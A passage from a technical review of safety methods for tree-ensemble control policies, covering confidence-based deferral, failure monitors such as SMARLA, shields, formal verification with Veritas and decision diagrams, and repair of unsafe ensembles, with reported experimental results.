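| 0.90 | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Lower | 150 | 33 | 22% |

With a harm of 50 per error, a deferral cost of 1 and a perfect fallback, the possible thresholds compare as follows:

| The policy acts | Coverage | Risk | Total cost |
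|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | – | 1,000 |
| If all trees agree | 50% | 0.6% | 650 |
| From a vote share of 0.95 | 70% | 1.1% | 700 |
| From a vote share of 0.90 | 85% | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| Always | 100% | 5.0% | 2,500 |

The cheapest choice is to act only when all trees agree. At a vote-share threshold of 0.90, the average risk is 2.0%, which equals the break-even error rate, so the policy saves nothing compared with having no policy. Losses on the decisions with a lower vote share cancel the savings from the unanimous ones. The cost rule therefore has to apply to the least confident decisions that the policy would still make, not to the average.

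To choose a threshold, a developer records runs not used for training or calibration, computes the total loss at each threshold, picks the threshold with the lowest loss and checks it on further runs. As in calibration, all decisions from a run should stay in the same set. Confirming that errors are rare requires a lot of data. Even if no errors occur, a developer needs 149 independent decisions to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%.

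*Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) starts from a limit on failures instead of costs. It assumes a fallback that never fails, so giving the policy more decisions can only add failures. The method picks a threshold that keeps the failure rate on calibration data within the limit, with an allowance for the next, unseen decision. If that decision is counted as a failure, a limit of 1% permits up to 9 failures in 1,000 calibration decisions. The forest above could then act whenever its vote share is at least 0.95, since it makes 8 errors at that threshold. The limit applies to all decisions, including the fallback's, so the failure rate among the policy's own decisions can be higher, here 1.1%. The proof also assumes that the calibration decisions and the new one are exchangeable, which is usually false for decisions from a run of a policy.

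### Comparing a learner with its teacher

Handover rules also matter during training, because a half-trained learner may cause an accident when it acts. Like VIPER, DAgger, an imitation method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), has the expert label states from runs in which the learner may act. DAgger then retrains the learner on all the data collected so far.

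Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, addressed this with an ensemble of neural networks whose actions are numbers, such as the torque of a motor. The learner acts only if it meets two conditions:

(average action − expert's action)² ≤ τ, and variance of the members' actions ≤ χ.

The condition on the expert's action catches confident mistakes, in which all members agree on an action far from the expert's. Their variance is then small, but the discrepancy is large. In unfamiliar states, the average may match the expert's action by chance even though the ensemble has learned nothing about the region, and the condition on variance catches these cases.

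Menda and colleagues first compared the conditions on a simulated pendulum, using ten networks. They set the thresholds so that each condition let the learner act in an equally large part of the state space. The variance condition let it act around the states in the training data, while the discrepancy condition let it act in scattered regions, some of them dangerous, where it matched the expert by chance.

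They then trained five networks to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The variance condition produced a better learner than the discrepancy condition for the same loss in the joint score of learner and expert. Using both conditions made the joint system more cautious and always improved its score, but it improved the learner at only one setting, and only slightly. The task has no strict definition of failure, so these scores measure distance covered rather than safety.

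The method assumes that unfamiliar states are more dangerous, which fits an expert who keeps well away from hazards. The assumption fails if the expert regularly has to pass close to danger, as on a narrow bridge. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that the method conflates familiarity with safety. They also leave open how to choose τ and χ.

No version of EnsembleDAgger for forests appears to have been published, and applying the method directly would lose much of its value. The pendulum result depends on the variance growing away from the data, but the trees of a forest can all give the same output far outside it. The discrepancy condition also works differently when actions come from a short list, because the learner's action either matches the expert's or does not. If the learner may act only when the two match, the run is the same as if the expert had acted throughout, so the learner never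 visits the states that its own mistakes would lead to. A more useful condition would allow the learner to take a different action when the expert estimates that the loss in value is small.

Kobayashi (2026) argues in *CubeDAgger* that switching control from the learner to a human expert is itself a problem, because the expert needs time to react and the sudden change in commands can destabilise a moving robot. CubeDAgger instead computes a weighted compromise between the actions of all ensemble members and the expert. It also trains the members to keep their disagreement within the threshold, and adds slowly varying noise so that the learner explores more situations.

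In three simulated tasks, EnsembleDAgger with a loose discrepancy threshold caused large drops in performance while it collected data. A strict threshold prevented the drops but produced a less robust learner. CubeDAgger kept performance higher than the loose setting did, and its learners were also more robust. In another test, a human operator taught a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls. Under EnsembleDAgger, the operator made exaggerated movements to regain control, and the robot hit walls when control suddenly switched. After 30 minutes of training with CubeDAgger, the learned policies scooped up all three balls in 8 of 15 attempts. This comparison is weak evidence, because Kobayashi stopped the EnsembleDAgger test after one trial. The compromise also requires actions that can be averaged, so it doesn't work for a policy that can only choose between left and right.

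A forest with a fallback has already run at large scale in a cloud data centre. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system that decides whether to reboot a server that has stopped responding or move its virtual machines to another one. A causal forest, which estimates how much difference an action makes, predicts which choice will cause less downtime. A fallback changes the decision when the model has low confidence. Under separate rules, the system chooses the action that uses fewer servers if the predicted reduction in downtime is minor, and replaces a reboot with a move if the same server fails repeatedly within a short time.

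After deployment, average downtime was 53% lower and the interruption rate 49.5% lower than under the previous hand-written rules. These figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the fallback contributed. The forest's uncertainty does at least concern the right quantity, which is the outcome of an action rather than agreement with a teacher.

### Predicting violations with a separate monitor

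A developer can train a separate model to predict failure instead of using the policy's confidence. *SMARLA* uses a random forest to monitor a neural agent. The agent computes a value for every action in each state. SMARLA divides these values by a constant d and rounds them up, so that states with similar values for every action fall into one group. The forest's input is a list of zeros and ones that shows which groups the run has visited so far. The forest learns from runs that each have a single label, safe or unsafe. At every step of a new run, it estimates the probability that the run will end in a safety violation.

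For the cart-pole task, the training data were 2,200 runs, 215 of them unsafe. A violation there means that the cart leaves its track. The mountain-car task, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, counts crossing the left border as a violation, and the highway task counts collisions. In 1,000 new runs of each task, the results were:

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average lead time |
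|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 105 steps |
| Mountain car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The monitor was excellent on the two simple tasks. On the highway, it missed a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. Counting how often a run visited each group, instead of only recording whether it did, improved predictions late in highway runs but increased the number of false alarms to 67.

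These results use a cautious alarm rule. SMARLA computes an interval around the forest's average prediction,

average ± 1.96 · (standard deviation across trees) / √(number of trees),

and raises the alarm when the upper end reaches 50%. On cart-pole, this happened at step 41 on average. Waiting for the average itself to reach 50% delayed the alarm to step 49 and reduced the false alarms from 11 to 2. Waiting for the lower end delayed it to step 57 and left no false alarms. However, like the standard error of a vote share, the interval measures only the noise from having a limited number of trees. A larger forest would bring the three rules closer together without knowing more about the danger. Lowering the 50% threshold is a more direct way to get earlier alarms.

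A monitor trained on the outcomes of runs can catch mistakes that the policy's own confidence misses. If every tree in a policy copies the teacher's turn into a wall, the vote share is 1, but the runs end in collisions, which the monitor can learn to predict. The monitor also estimates the probability of failure, so once that estimate is calibrated, the developer can weigh it directly against the disadvantages of deferring.

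However, the monitor must be trained on failures, whereas the policy's confidence can be computed without any. The cart-pole agent failed in about one run in ten. For a policy that fails once in 100,000 runs, collecting 215 unsafe runs would take more than 21 million runs. The monitor is also specific to the policy it was trained on, because a retrained policy may fail in other ways. And since SMARLA reads only the agent's action values, it can miss the same differences between states that the agent misses. For a tree-ensemble policy, two states that reach the same leaves have the same values, so the monitor could tell them apart only by what happened earlier in the run. Giving the monitor the state variables as well would avoid this.

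### How handover fails

Even a correct alarm may come too late. SMARLA's lead times are measured from the alarm to the violation, but failure can become unavoidable under any policy long before the violation occurs. The researchers let each run continue after the alarm to measure these times, so the experiment did not test whether a fallback could have prevented the violations. In the earlier truck example, an alarm just before the last action would have a lead time of one step but come too late for braking.

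The acrobatic robot in *Continue, Abort, or Fall* continues a manoeuvre only while the predicted chance of completing it stays above a threshold. A higher threshold makes the robot abort earlier, which leaves more time to recover but also interrupts more manoeuvres that would have succeeded. When recovery no longer looks possible, the robot switches to a second fallback, in which it stops trying to stay upright and limits the damage of the fall.

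The fallback may itself be unsafe in the states where it takes over. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) added a failure detector and a fallback to a camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft. The states from which the system would fail shrank from 25.75% of the state space to 14.83%, so more than half of the dangerous states remained.

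Simple fallbacks also depend on unstated assumptions. For example, a robot that holds its last command while confidence is low may follow a command that no longer suits its surroundings. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV-UGV Cooperative Systems* (2026) tested the fallback separately by keeping the predictor, the thresholds and every decision to accept or reject a prediction fixed, and changing only the command that the vehicle followed after a rejection. Without such a test, a developer might blame the threshold for a fault in the fallback.

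Control can also switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback. A forest's vote share jumps at the edges of leaf boxes, so a small movement of the robot can take the vote share across the threshold and back. *AutoIntervene* (2026) uses separate thresholds, set on held-out expert runs, for taking control from a robot policy and for returning it, and requires several consecutive evaluations to give the same result before each change. These measures prevent rapid switching but not slow loops. For example, a policy can drive towards a post, hand over to a fallback that backs away until confidence is high again, and then return to the post. A wider gap between the thresholds only makes the loop longer. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* avoids loops by making every handover irreversible until the manoeuvre ends.

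*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) analyses runs in which the learned policy supplies at most m actions. The fallback controls the rest of the run, which these actions split into at most m + 1 stretches. If each stretch has at most a 0.1% chance of ending in failure, a run with ten learned actions has at most eleven stretches, and the chance that any of them ends in failure is at most 1.1%. This figure excludes any risk from the learned actions themselves.

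Deferral changes which states occur, so a threshold or conformal cut-off chosen from runs in which the policy always acted may no longer fit. If the policy is less confident in the states that the fallback leads to, it defers more often than expected, and a human operator may receive far more requests than planned. The remedy is to test the policy, threshold and fallback together, and to repeat the test after any of them changes.

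### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield blocks dangerous actions using a model of the environment rather than the policy's confidence. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a classical shield as one that allows an action only if every state it can lead to is safe. If the policy chooses any other action, the shield replaces it with an allowed one. It therefore blocks exactly the decisions that count as faults and never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

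The truck example shows a shield's advantage over a confidence threshold. The policy holds the truck's speed at 3 with 7 positions left and again with 4 left. If both states reach the same leaves, the policy's confidence is the same in both. Stopping from speed 3 takes 3 positions. The shield allows the action in the first state because holding speed would leave 4 positions, and blocks it in the second because only 1 would be left. If the truck brakes in the second state instead, it has 2 positions left at speed 2 and needs only 1 to stop.

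Classical shields are often too strict when outcomes are random, because they block any action with even a tiny chance of leading to failure. A common alternative, the δ-shield, compares the risk of an action with the lowest risk achievable in the current state, assuming the safest behaviour afterwards. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions whose risk is at most twice the lowest. But the shield sets this limit anew in every state. If the lowest risk is 2% at the start, three allowed actions can raise it to 4%, 8% and then 16%, even if the user wanted at most 10%.

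Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. In their example, a run reaches one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a harmless action and one that certainly leads to failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. The shield's only information is the state reached and the action chosen there, which can be the same for both policies. To guarantee the limit, it has to block the fatal action in at least one state, which interferes with the safe policy that takes the fatal action only in that state.

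Shields also depend on the accuracy of their model. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the possible transitions are known but estimate their probabilities during training. If an action's risk is estimated at between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks it and an optimistic one allows it. Too much caution can keep the agent from collecting the data that would narrow this range. When no action is safe enough, the shield allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe. It also does not count risks taken earlier in the run, so limiting the risk at each step does not limit the risk of the whole run.

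Confidence and shields can work together if confidence cannot override the shield. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a robot that considers several possible actions. A learned model ranks them by predicted progress, risk and uncertainty. A fixed program then removes every action that breaks a rule about collisions, joint limits or stopping distance. The robot takes the best-ranked action that remains, so a rejected action stays rejected however confident the model is. A large penalty for predicted collisions could not replace the fixed program, because no penalty would apply when the model wrongly predicted no collision.

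The rule about stopping distance also addresses the problem of late handover. The robot may take an action only if it can still brake safely afterward. If no action meets this condition, it brakes, then tries to back up, then looks for new actions, and finally asks a person.

Zhong and colleagues tested each part in 600 simulated runs:

| Configuration | Task success | Collisions | Robot stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
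| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| With shield | 55% | 4% | 17% |
| With learned ranking | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| With both | 62% | 3% | 9% |

The shield accounts for most of the reduction in collisions. Adding the ranking to the shield mainly helped the robot finish its task, since the difference between 4% and 3% collisions could easily be chance. The gain in success from adding the shield to the ranking was not statistically significant either. All three researchers work for a company that develops such control systems. They did not test the design on a real robot. The design's guarantee covers only the hazards in the shield's model, so a glass door that the sensors miss or a person who steps into the robot's path can still cause a collision.

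A tree-ensemble policy fits this design easily because it already scores every action. The shield removes unsafe actions, just as the applicability filter removes impossible ones, and the policy takes the highest-scoring action left. The developer can then compute confidence over the remaining actions and use it to decide when to ask a person. A wrong confidence value would waste time or reduce reward, but it could not make the policy take an action that the shield had blocked.

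## Checking safety by proof, and repairing the ensemble

Confidence describes one decision at a time, so high confidence in every tested state doesn't prove that a policy never fails. For a tree ensemble, a program can often prove that the policy never fails. The policy takes the same action in every state that reaches the same leaves, so the program can check a box of states at once.

### Reasoning about boxes

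In the three-tree example, the state v1 = 4, v2 = 7, v3 = 2 reaches a leaf of the first tree with the box v1 ≥ 3, v2 ≥ 4, v3 < 3. Suppose the leaf boxes in the other two trees are 2 ≤ v1 < 5, v3 < 4 and v1 ≥ 4, 5 ≤ v2 < 8. A state reaches all three leaves exactly when

4 ≤ v1 < 5, 5 ≤ v2 < 8 and v3 < 3.

A program computes this overlap by taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit for each variable. The totals are 12 and 14 throughout the overlap, so the policy takes the second action in every state there, even if the variables are continuous and the overlap contains infinitely many states. The overlaps for all possible combinations of leaves cover the whole state space, so a finite number of checks can prove a statement about every state.

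That number can be very large, as the house-price example showed. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) found its method practical for up to 25 trees, each up to 20 levels deep, as long as the data had few variables. Newer methods rule out many combinations without examining them one by one.

### The largest lead of a forbidden action

Veritas, a program that Devos, Meert and Davis introduced in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2021), treats verification as an optimisation problem. Jain and colleagues apply it to policies. Given a target action t and a region R, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each variable, Veritas looks for

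max over s in R of [F_t(s) − max over a ≠ t of F_a(s)].

The expression in square brackets is the target action's lead over the highest-scoring other action. Where it is positive, the policy takes the target action, and the lead equals the score gap. If the policy must never take the target action in R, a positive maximum is the largest score gap the policy can have for that action there.

Suppose a robot must not drive forward when it is within a metre of a wall, and its only other action is to turn. Within this region, each of two trees has two leaves, separated by a threshold at speed 2:

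| Forward score minus turn score | Speed below 2 | Speed 2 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Tree 2 | −3 | +2 |
| Sum | −4 | −2 |

The trees' highest values add up to −1 + 2 = +1, which would let driving forward win, but no state can reach both leaves because they require different speeds. Veritas repeatedly divides the region until only one leaf per tree remains, and finds a maximum of −2. Driving forward therefore loses by at least 2 points in every state of the region.

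A positive maximum also shows whether a confidence-based fallback would prevent the forbidden action. If the maximum is 6, the robot drives forward with a score gap of 6 in some state near the wall, and a fallback that takes over whenever the gap is below 3 would not prevent this mistake. If the maximum is 0.5, the same fallback would prevent every forbidden decision in the region. Veritas can therefore prove that a confidence threshold works for a particular action and region, which no number of test runs can do.

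If Veritas runs out of time, it may give only lower and upper bounds on the maximum, but an upper bound below zero is still a proof. In experiments in the preprint *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020), the gap between the bounds grew with the number and depth of the trees.

### Why one decision is not enough

A policy can fail a one-step check and still be safe. Suppose a robot approaches a wall one step at a time. It drives forward at a distance of 3 or more and turns away at a distance of 2, which ends the run. At a distance of 1, it would drive into the wall. Veritas would find this mistake, but a robot that starts 10 steps away never gets that close.

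A policy can also pass every one-step check and still crash. Suppose a rule forbids the truck in the earlier example from driving past the end of its road if another action would keep it on the road. If the truck holds its speed at 3 with 4 positions left, it obeys the rule, because 1 position remains afterwards. In the next step, every action takes the truck past the end, so the rule forbids none of them and the truck crashes without breaking it.

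Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make the same distinction for neural policies. They describe one-step checks as the most mature kind of verification, but note that they ignore how a policy's actions determine its later states. Checking whole runs requires a model of the environment and much more computation.

One-step checks would suffice if a developer could describe a set of states that contains every start state and no failures, and prove that the policy never leaves it. Such a set is usually hard to find by hand. The methods below either construct one or compute all the states the policy can reach.

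### Grouping states by predicates

Jain and colleagues verify whole runs with policy predicate abstraction, a method first developed for neural policies. The method groups states by the answers to yes-or-no questions, called predicates. For the robot in the corridor, the questions "Is the distance 0?" and "Is the distance less than 5?" divide the states into three groups: far (5 or more), near (1 to 4) and crashed (0).

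The method links one group to another if the policy can move from at least one state in the first to at least one state in the second. The far group links to the near group because the robot drives from a distance of 5 to 4. The near group links to the crashed group because the policy would drive forward at a distance of 1. These links form a path from the start to a crash, but no real run follows it because the robot turns away at a distance of 2.

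The method then adds a predicate that rules out the false path, such as "Is the distance less than 2?" This splits the near group into distances of 2 to 4 and a distance of 1. The policy never moves the robot from a distance of 2 to 4 to a distance of 1, so no path leads to a crash and the proof is complete. The proof needs only four groups, whether the robot starts 10 or 10,000 steps from the wall.

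Grouping states can add false paths, but it keeps all the real ones. So if no path leads from a start state to a failure after grouping, the policy is safe.

Veritas checks whether each link exists, but it accepts only limits on single variables. A link also involves conditions on several variables, such as y − x = 3, and the relation between the current state and the next. Jain and colleagues add the next state's variables as inputs and express the conditions as extra trees, like those that penalise impossible actions. For example, one tree subtracts a large penalty from the target action's score when x = 1 and y = 3, because y − x is then 2 rather than 3.

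For whole-number variables, this takes one tree for each violating combination of values, so the number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition. Continuous variables have infinitely many values, but the policy treats all values between two neighbouring thresholds the same way, so Jain and colleagues build the extra trees from these intervals.

They tested the method on stacking blocks (Blocksworld), delivering packages by truck (Transport), the Airbus logistics task (Beluga) and the small robot. Each verification had a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. They also replaced Veritas with two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and Gurobi. Gurobi was comparably fast on the smallest Blocksworld tasks, but in all other comparisons Veritas was at least ten times as fast.

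Some tree ensembles took only seconds to verify, while verification of their neural teachers did not finish in 12 hours. Predicate abstraction also did better than nuXmv, a general-purpose verification program, on Blocksworld and most Transport tasks. But on Beluga and a version of Transport with an extra input variable, some nuXmv methods were faster when the policy could choose only among applicable actions.

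On the robot task, nuXmv ran out of time or memory in every case. For the robot policies trained on a safe teacher, predicate abstraction took no longer when the robot started farther from the obstacle. Jain and colleagues say this is because the method always found the same small reason for safety, as in the corridor example.

### Searching with decision diagrams

Schubert and Höller compute the states that a policy can reach without grouping them by predicates. They store sets of states as binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram encodes each state as a series of bits and tests them one at a time until they determine whether the state belongs to the set. It merges identical parts and skips bits that don't affect the result. For example, if a three-bit variable runs from 0 to 7, the set of all states where it is at least 4 requires only one test, however many other variables there are, because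 the first bit determines the result.

The search proceeds as follows:

1. Begin with the set of all start states.
2. If the set contains a failed state, report that the policy is unsafe.
3. Remove the goal states, where runs end.
4. Divide the remaining states by the action that the policy takes, and compute every state that these actions can lead to.
5. Return to step 2 with the resulting set. If the search finds nothing new, report that the policy is safe.

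Since the sets are exact, every failure that the search finds belongs to a real run.

Dividing the states by action is the difficult part. One version of the method does this for the entire state space before the search. It goes through combinations of leaves and stops early when no other action's score can reach the leading action's, as in the earlier example with a lead of 13. Another version turns each tree into a diagram with score vectors at its ends, and adds up the diagrams. In both versions, this preparation usually took far longer than the search. The most successful version adds up the trees' diagrams during the search and makes them accurate only for the states just reached.

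Schubert and Höller compared this version with predicate abstraction on 30 policies, again with limits of 12 hours and 4 GB. The times below are in seconds:

| Task | Policy | Predicate abstraction | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six blocks | Forest of 10 trees | 2,118 | 12 |
| Eight blocks | 30 boosted trees | 12,140 | 1,459 |
| Eight blocks | Forest of 5 trees | No result | 10 |
| Transport | 10 boosted trees | 1,075 | 2 |
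| Largest Beluga task | Forest of 20 trees | 26 | 4 |

On the smallest tasks, both methods took only a few seconds. Predicate abstraction solved 26 cases, and the new version solved the same 26 and one more. The slower version that goes through combinations of leaves in advance solved another two, both forests with trees up to 15 levels deep. Of the 30 policies, 28 are safe and one Transport policy is unsafe. The last, an ensemble of 20 boosted trees for stacking eight blocks, remains undecided, although the search showed that it cannot fail within 28 steps.

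These results make decision diagrams the better first choice for policies with whole-number variables. They solve only slightly more cases, but some proofs that took half an hour now take seconds. However, the comparison covers only policies without the applicability filter. Decision diagrams also do not handle continuous variables, so tasks like the robot's still need predicate abstraction.

Continuous systems are difficult even for a single tree. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues prove in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that no algorithm can decide safety in every case, even for systems that move in the simplest ways. König and colleagues divide boxes exactly at a tree's thresholds, but they can only approximate how the cart-pole system moves a box. In each step, the resulting box was typically at most 0.02% too wide. This excess accumulates, because a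 box that slightly crosses a threshold splits into two boxes with different actions. The boxes can then fill the memory before the proof is complete.

### Repairing unsafe decisions

When verification finds that a policy is unsafe, a developer could train another one and hope that it passes. Cascioli and colleagues instead repair the existing ensemble in a loop:

1. Search for unsafe runs by fuzzing.
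2. Use fault analysis to find the decisions that made failure unavoidable.
3. Change the ensemble so that it takes a different action in each of these states.
4. Repeat until fuzzing finds no new faults, then try to prove the policy safe. If verification finds another unsafe run, return to step 2.

The new part is the third step. If the ensemble takes the faulty action b in state s, the new leaf values must satisfy

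new total for b in s < highest new total of any other applicable action in s.

The program looks for leaf values that meet this condition for every fault with the smallest sum of absolute changes. In the three-tree example, suppose the second action is a fault. Its total is 14, compared with 12 for the first action. Lowering its value in the second tree's leaf from 8 to 5.99 reduces its total to 11.99, so the policy takes the first action instead.

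The change affects every state that reaches this leaf, so it can correct similar mistakes elsewhere but can also change good decisions. In the truck example, the states with 7 and 4 positions left reach the same leaves. Any change to the leaf values that corrects the fault with 4 left therefore also changes the harmless decision with 7 left, and the truck slows down too early.

No leaf values can correct all the faults if two states reach the same leaves and have the same two applicable actions, but a different action is faulty in each. The program then adds a tree that separates the two states. The new tree's leaf values start at zero, so it changes no decision until the program adjusts them.

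The policy may still choose an unsafe action in a repaired state, because the condition excludes only the known fault. If the replacement action is also unsafe, a later round has to find and exclude it too. Cascioli and colleagues prove that the loop eventually produces a safe policy if there are finitely many states, every start state is safe, and time and memory are unlimited.

In their experiments, the whole loop had a limit of 72 hours, with 12 hours for each verification and 3 hours for each repair. They used up to 10,000 start states for debugging and, where a task had enough of them, 10,000 different ones for evaluation. A start state counts as unsafe if at least one possible run from it fails. Where it was impractical to check every run, they sampled 100. The results include:

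| Task | Unsafe start states | Runs that reach the goal | Faults found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beluga, 4 jigs | 100% → 0% | 85% → 100% | 203 | Proved safe |
| Beluga, 5 jigs | 100% → 0% | 69% → 100% | 2,574 | Proved safe |
| Beluga, 6 jigs | 99% → no result | 86% → no result | 6,196 | Repair timed out |
| One-way road, large | 100% → 1.2% | 0% → 99% | 11,349 | Verification timed out |
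| Two-way icy road, small | 100% → 0% | 17% → 14% | 989 | Proved safe |
| Eight blocks, costs hidden | 1.1% → 0% | 92% → 78% | 1 | Proved safe |
| Eight blocks, costs visible | 1.3% → 0% | 92% → 37% | 15 | Verification timed out |
| Inverted pendulum | 2.9% → 0% | 97% → 100% | 357 | Verification ran out of memory |

(Jigs are the supports that carry the aircraft parts. In the two Blocksworld tasks, the policy either can or cannot observe the costs of its actions.)

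Of the 21 tasks that Cascioli and colleagues report, 6 ended with a proof of safety. In 12, the policy became safer but verification ran out of time or memory. The other 3 had no safe policy, too little memory for fault analysis or too little time for repair. Where verification did not finish, a result of 0% unsafe start states means only that the evaluation found none. If a task has too many start states to check them all, finding no unsafe ones among 10,000 is still compatible with an unsafe share of up to about 0.03%.

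Fuzzing found most of the failures and took much less computation than verification. On the small two-way icy road, however, the loop without verification left 29% of start states unsafe. Verification found an unsafe run that fuzzing had missed, and another repair reduced the share of unsafe start states to zero.

Cascioli and colleagues compared their repair with a simpler one that adds a penalty tree for each fault. A penalty tree lowers the faulty action's score only in the faulty state. On the Beluga task with 4 jigs, penalty trees for the same faults still left 79% of start states unsafe. Their own repair, which changes the leaf values, reduced the share to zero, so it must have corrected many faults that the loop had not found.

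On Blocksworld, changing the leaf values again affected other states, but here it did harm. With costs hidden, this repair and a penalty tree for the single fault both reduced the unsafe share to zero, but the policy reached the goal in only 78% of runs after the leaf values changed, compared with 93% with the penalty tree. Cascioli and colleagues report that the repairs made the Blocksworld policies go round in circles, which still counts as safe. They describe Blocksworld as the only case where repair reduced goal-reaching, but it also fell slightly on the small two-way icy road, from 17% to 14%.

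Further training can also make a policy safer. König and colleagues start half of their additional training runs in states from which their verifier could not prove a single-tree policy safe. On a mountain-car task that required the car to reach the goal within 200 steps, 53 of 60 attempts ended with a proof, compared with 46 when the same procedure used ordinary start states. On cart-pole, the average length of the proofs rose from 64 to at least 93 steps, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423. Unlike the change to the leaf values, further training does not guarantee that any particular faulty decision will change.

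### What repair does to confidence

In states where the repair changed the decision, the score gap between the corrected action and the next-best action may be very small. This is an inference from Cascioli and colleagues' optimisation problem, as they do not report score gaps.

Suppose the faulty action leads by 2, as in the three-tree example, and the repair gives another action a lead of m. Changing one leaf value by 1 changes the gap between two actions by at most 1, so the repair requires a total change of at least 2 + m. Minimising the total change therefore favours a small m. The condition requires only that m be greater than zero. In practice, the solver's numerical tolerance or a small margin chosen by the programmer sets the lower limit.

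With m = 0.01, the repair lowers the softmax confidence from 0.88 to 0.50. The policy now takes an action with a vote share of only 1/3, because a total change of 2.01 is too small to switch the vote of either tree that voted for the faulty action.

The gap can be large for some corrected faults. Suppose two faulty states share a leaf, and the faulty action leads by 2 in one state and by 5 in the other. Lowering the leaf value by 5.01 corrects both faults, and the new action then leads by 3.01 in the first state and 0.01 in the second. With thousands of faults, many corrected actions may have large leads, but at least one must be close to a tie, since otherwise the program could have corrected all the faults with smaller changes.

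Penalty trees have the opposite effect. If a tree subtracts 30 from the faulty action's total of 14, that total falls to −16. The other action, with a total of 12, then wins by 28, and the softmax confidence is almost exactly 1. Both repairs select the same action in this state, and neither adds evidence that the action is good, so the difference in confidence comes only from the method of repair.

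A small gap also makes the correction fragile. The decision is the same throughout the box of states that reach the same leaves, but in a neighbouring state that reaches one different leaf, the policy may choose the faulty action again. Rounding the leaf values can also undo the correction. In the example, rounding to one decimal place turns totals of 12 and 11.99 into a tie.

A fallback that takes over when confidence is low will often do so in the states the developer has just repaired. This may be useful, because the policy has already made a serious mistake there, but the repaired ensemble will then rarely make the decisions that the repair was meant to correct. The developer also has to recalibrate the confidence measure after a repair, because the changed leaf values no longer come only from the training data.

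A developer could avoid near-ties by requiring the new action to win by a fixed margin, such as 1 point, but this would take larger changes to the leaf values and might alter more good decisions. Veritas could then search the region around each repaired state for the faulty action's largest lead. If even the largest lead were negative, that would prove that the fault does not return anywhere in that region.

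### What a proof assumes

Like a shield, a proof of safety depends on a model of the environment. If a truck's brakes always work in the model, the proof does not cover brake failure. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, but real systems face disturbances and change over time.

A model can allow for some uncertainty by including more outcomes than are really possible. Jain and colleagues did this for their robot because its sensor readings change in ways that their model could not represent exactly. A proof for the larger set of outcomes also holds for the real ones, as long as the set includes them all. However, verification may report a crash that could never happen.

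Some proofs cover only a limited number of steps. König and colleagues verified six cart-pole policies that all passed a 10-step check, the length used in earlier work on VIPER. For one of them, 12 of 100 million sampled start states led to a failure before step 200. The 10-step check missed these failures, and ordinary testing probably would have too.

A policy fails verification if it can fail at all, however unlikely the failure. No policy can therefore pass on an icy road where the truck may slip whatever it does. Cascioli and colleagues suggest allowing failures up to a chosen probability, but leave the fault analysis and verification this would require to future work.

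A proof covers only the failure that the developer has defined. In Jain and colleagues' version of Beluga, a state is unsafe if every rack is occupied, so a proof shows that the policy always keeps a rack free, but not that it ever delivers the parts to the factory. The Blocksworld policy that can't observe costs, for example, was provably safe after its repair but failed to reach the goal in 22% of runs.
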